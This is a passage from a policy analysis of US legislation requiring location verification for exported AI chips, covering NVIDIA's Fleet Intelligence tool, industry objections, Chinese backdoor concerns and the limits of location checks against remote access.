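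The best-known related bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, deals with sales instead of tracking. It would stop NVIDIA and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers put the act into the defence bill in July 2026, and that NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the restrictions. The ban would probably make smuggling more profitable and location checks more useful.

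On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the NDAA. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and names the AI OVERWATCH Act as the centrepiece. If these are the three bills from November, the Chip Security Act is one of them. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so inclusion would make enactment very likely. But on 4 December the final text was still to come, and no location requirement was law. If the president signed a location requirement that month with the committee's one-year deadline, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to act.

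### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that Foster said they never put this in writing, and that NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm it.

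Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, but he also supports the bill and was describing a private conversation. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts agreed with him in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s.

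The trade associations want validation at the scale of a worldwide deployment before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide that validation. Both sides have a point. A prototype shows that a chip can sign a message and return it promptly, which few engineers would doubt, but not how many of a million chips, behind the firewalls of hundreds of companies, would fail to answer on an ordinary day. The amount of work the leads create depends on that number, and CSET's proposed trial period is a sensible way to find it.

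### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built a tool that does part of the job. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. It uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News reported that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

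The company says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5–2 million H100s shipped in 2024 alone. The new requirement would apply to a cloud company like Megaspeed but, as worded, not to universities or to a middleman who buys servers and sends them straight to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said the tool helps detect and prevent smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

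The arrangement also differs from CSET's advice. NVIDIA sells the chips and provides the software that checks on them, and the customer under suspicion runs that software. An independent operator of the landmark servers would have less reason than NVIDIA to overlook a large buyer's missing chips.

### Backdoors and China's reaction

Requiring chips to have a tracking function could weaken their security, which is a more serious objection than cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies.

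On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. Its notice referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would be a gift to hackers, and distinguished it from optional software that the user controls.

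China's reaction gives NVIDIA a commercial reason to resist a mandate, since foreign customers who suspect that American chips send back information about them may buy others. A location check only requires the chip to sign a message, which data-centre GPUs can already do for attestation, whereas a kill switch requires it to accept an order to stop. CSIS notes that the 2025 draft avoided language suggesting compulsory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

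The distinction may not last. Foster's original plan in 2025 included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Newsroom America reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and that the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Reber's objection would apply much more strongly to that bill than to the Chip Security Act. NVIDIA has also moved somewhat from his position. Fleet Intelligence is software, as he preferred, but it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

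### A chip in the right place

A location check can't show what a chip is computing or for whom. All 30,000 accelerators in the running example could answer from the declared building while training an undeclared model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's reply to a landmark server would be the same in both cases.

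Export controls already face this problem, because a developer in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet without anyone moving it. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that computing services in third countries could otherwise bypass the restrictions (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to authorise it. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who a cloud company's customers are, and a landmark server can't identify them.

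A verifier of AI workloads could still use the list of chips that a location system needs. Signed reports and a meter on the declared building don't reveal accelerators that the operator doesn't declare. The central register that IAPS proposes alongside location checks would show that these chips exist and where they should be. The register would be incomplete, because an American export law wouldn't cover chips made by Chinese companies, and chips already smuggled into China are unlikely to respond to location checks.
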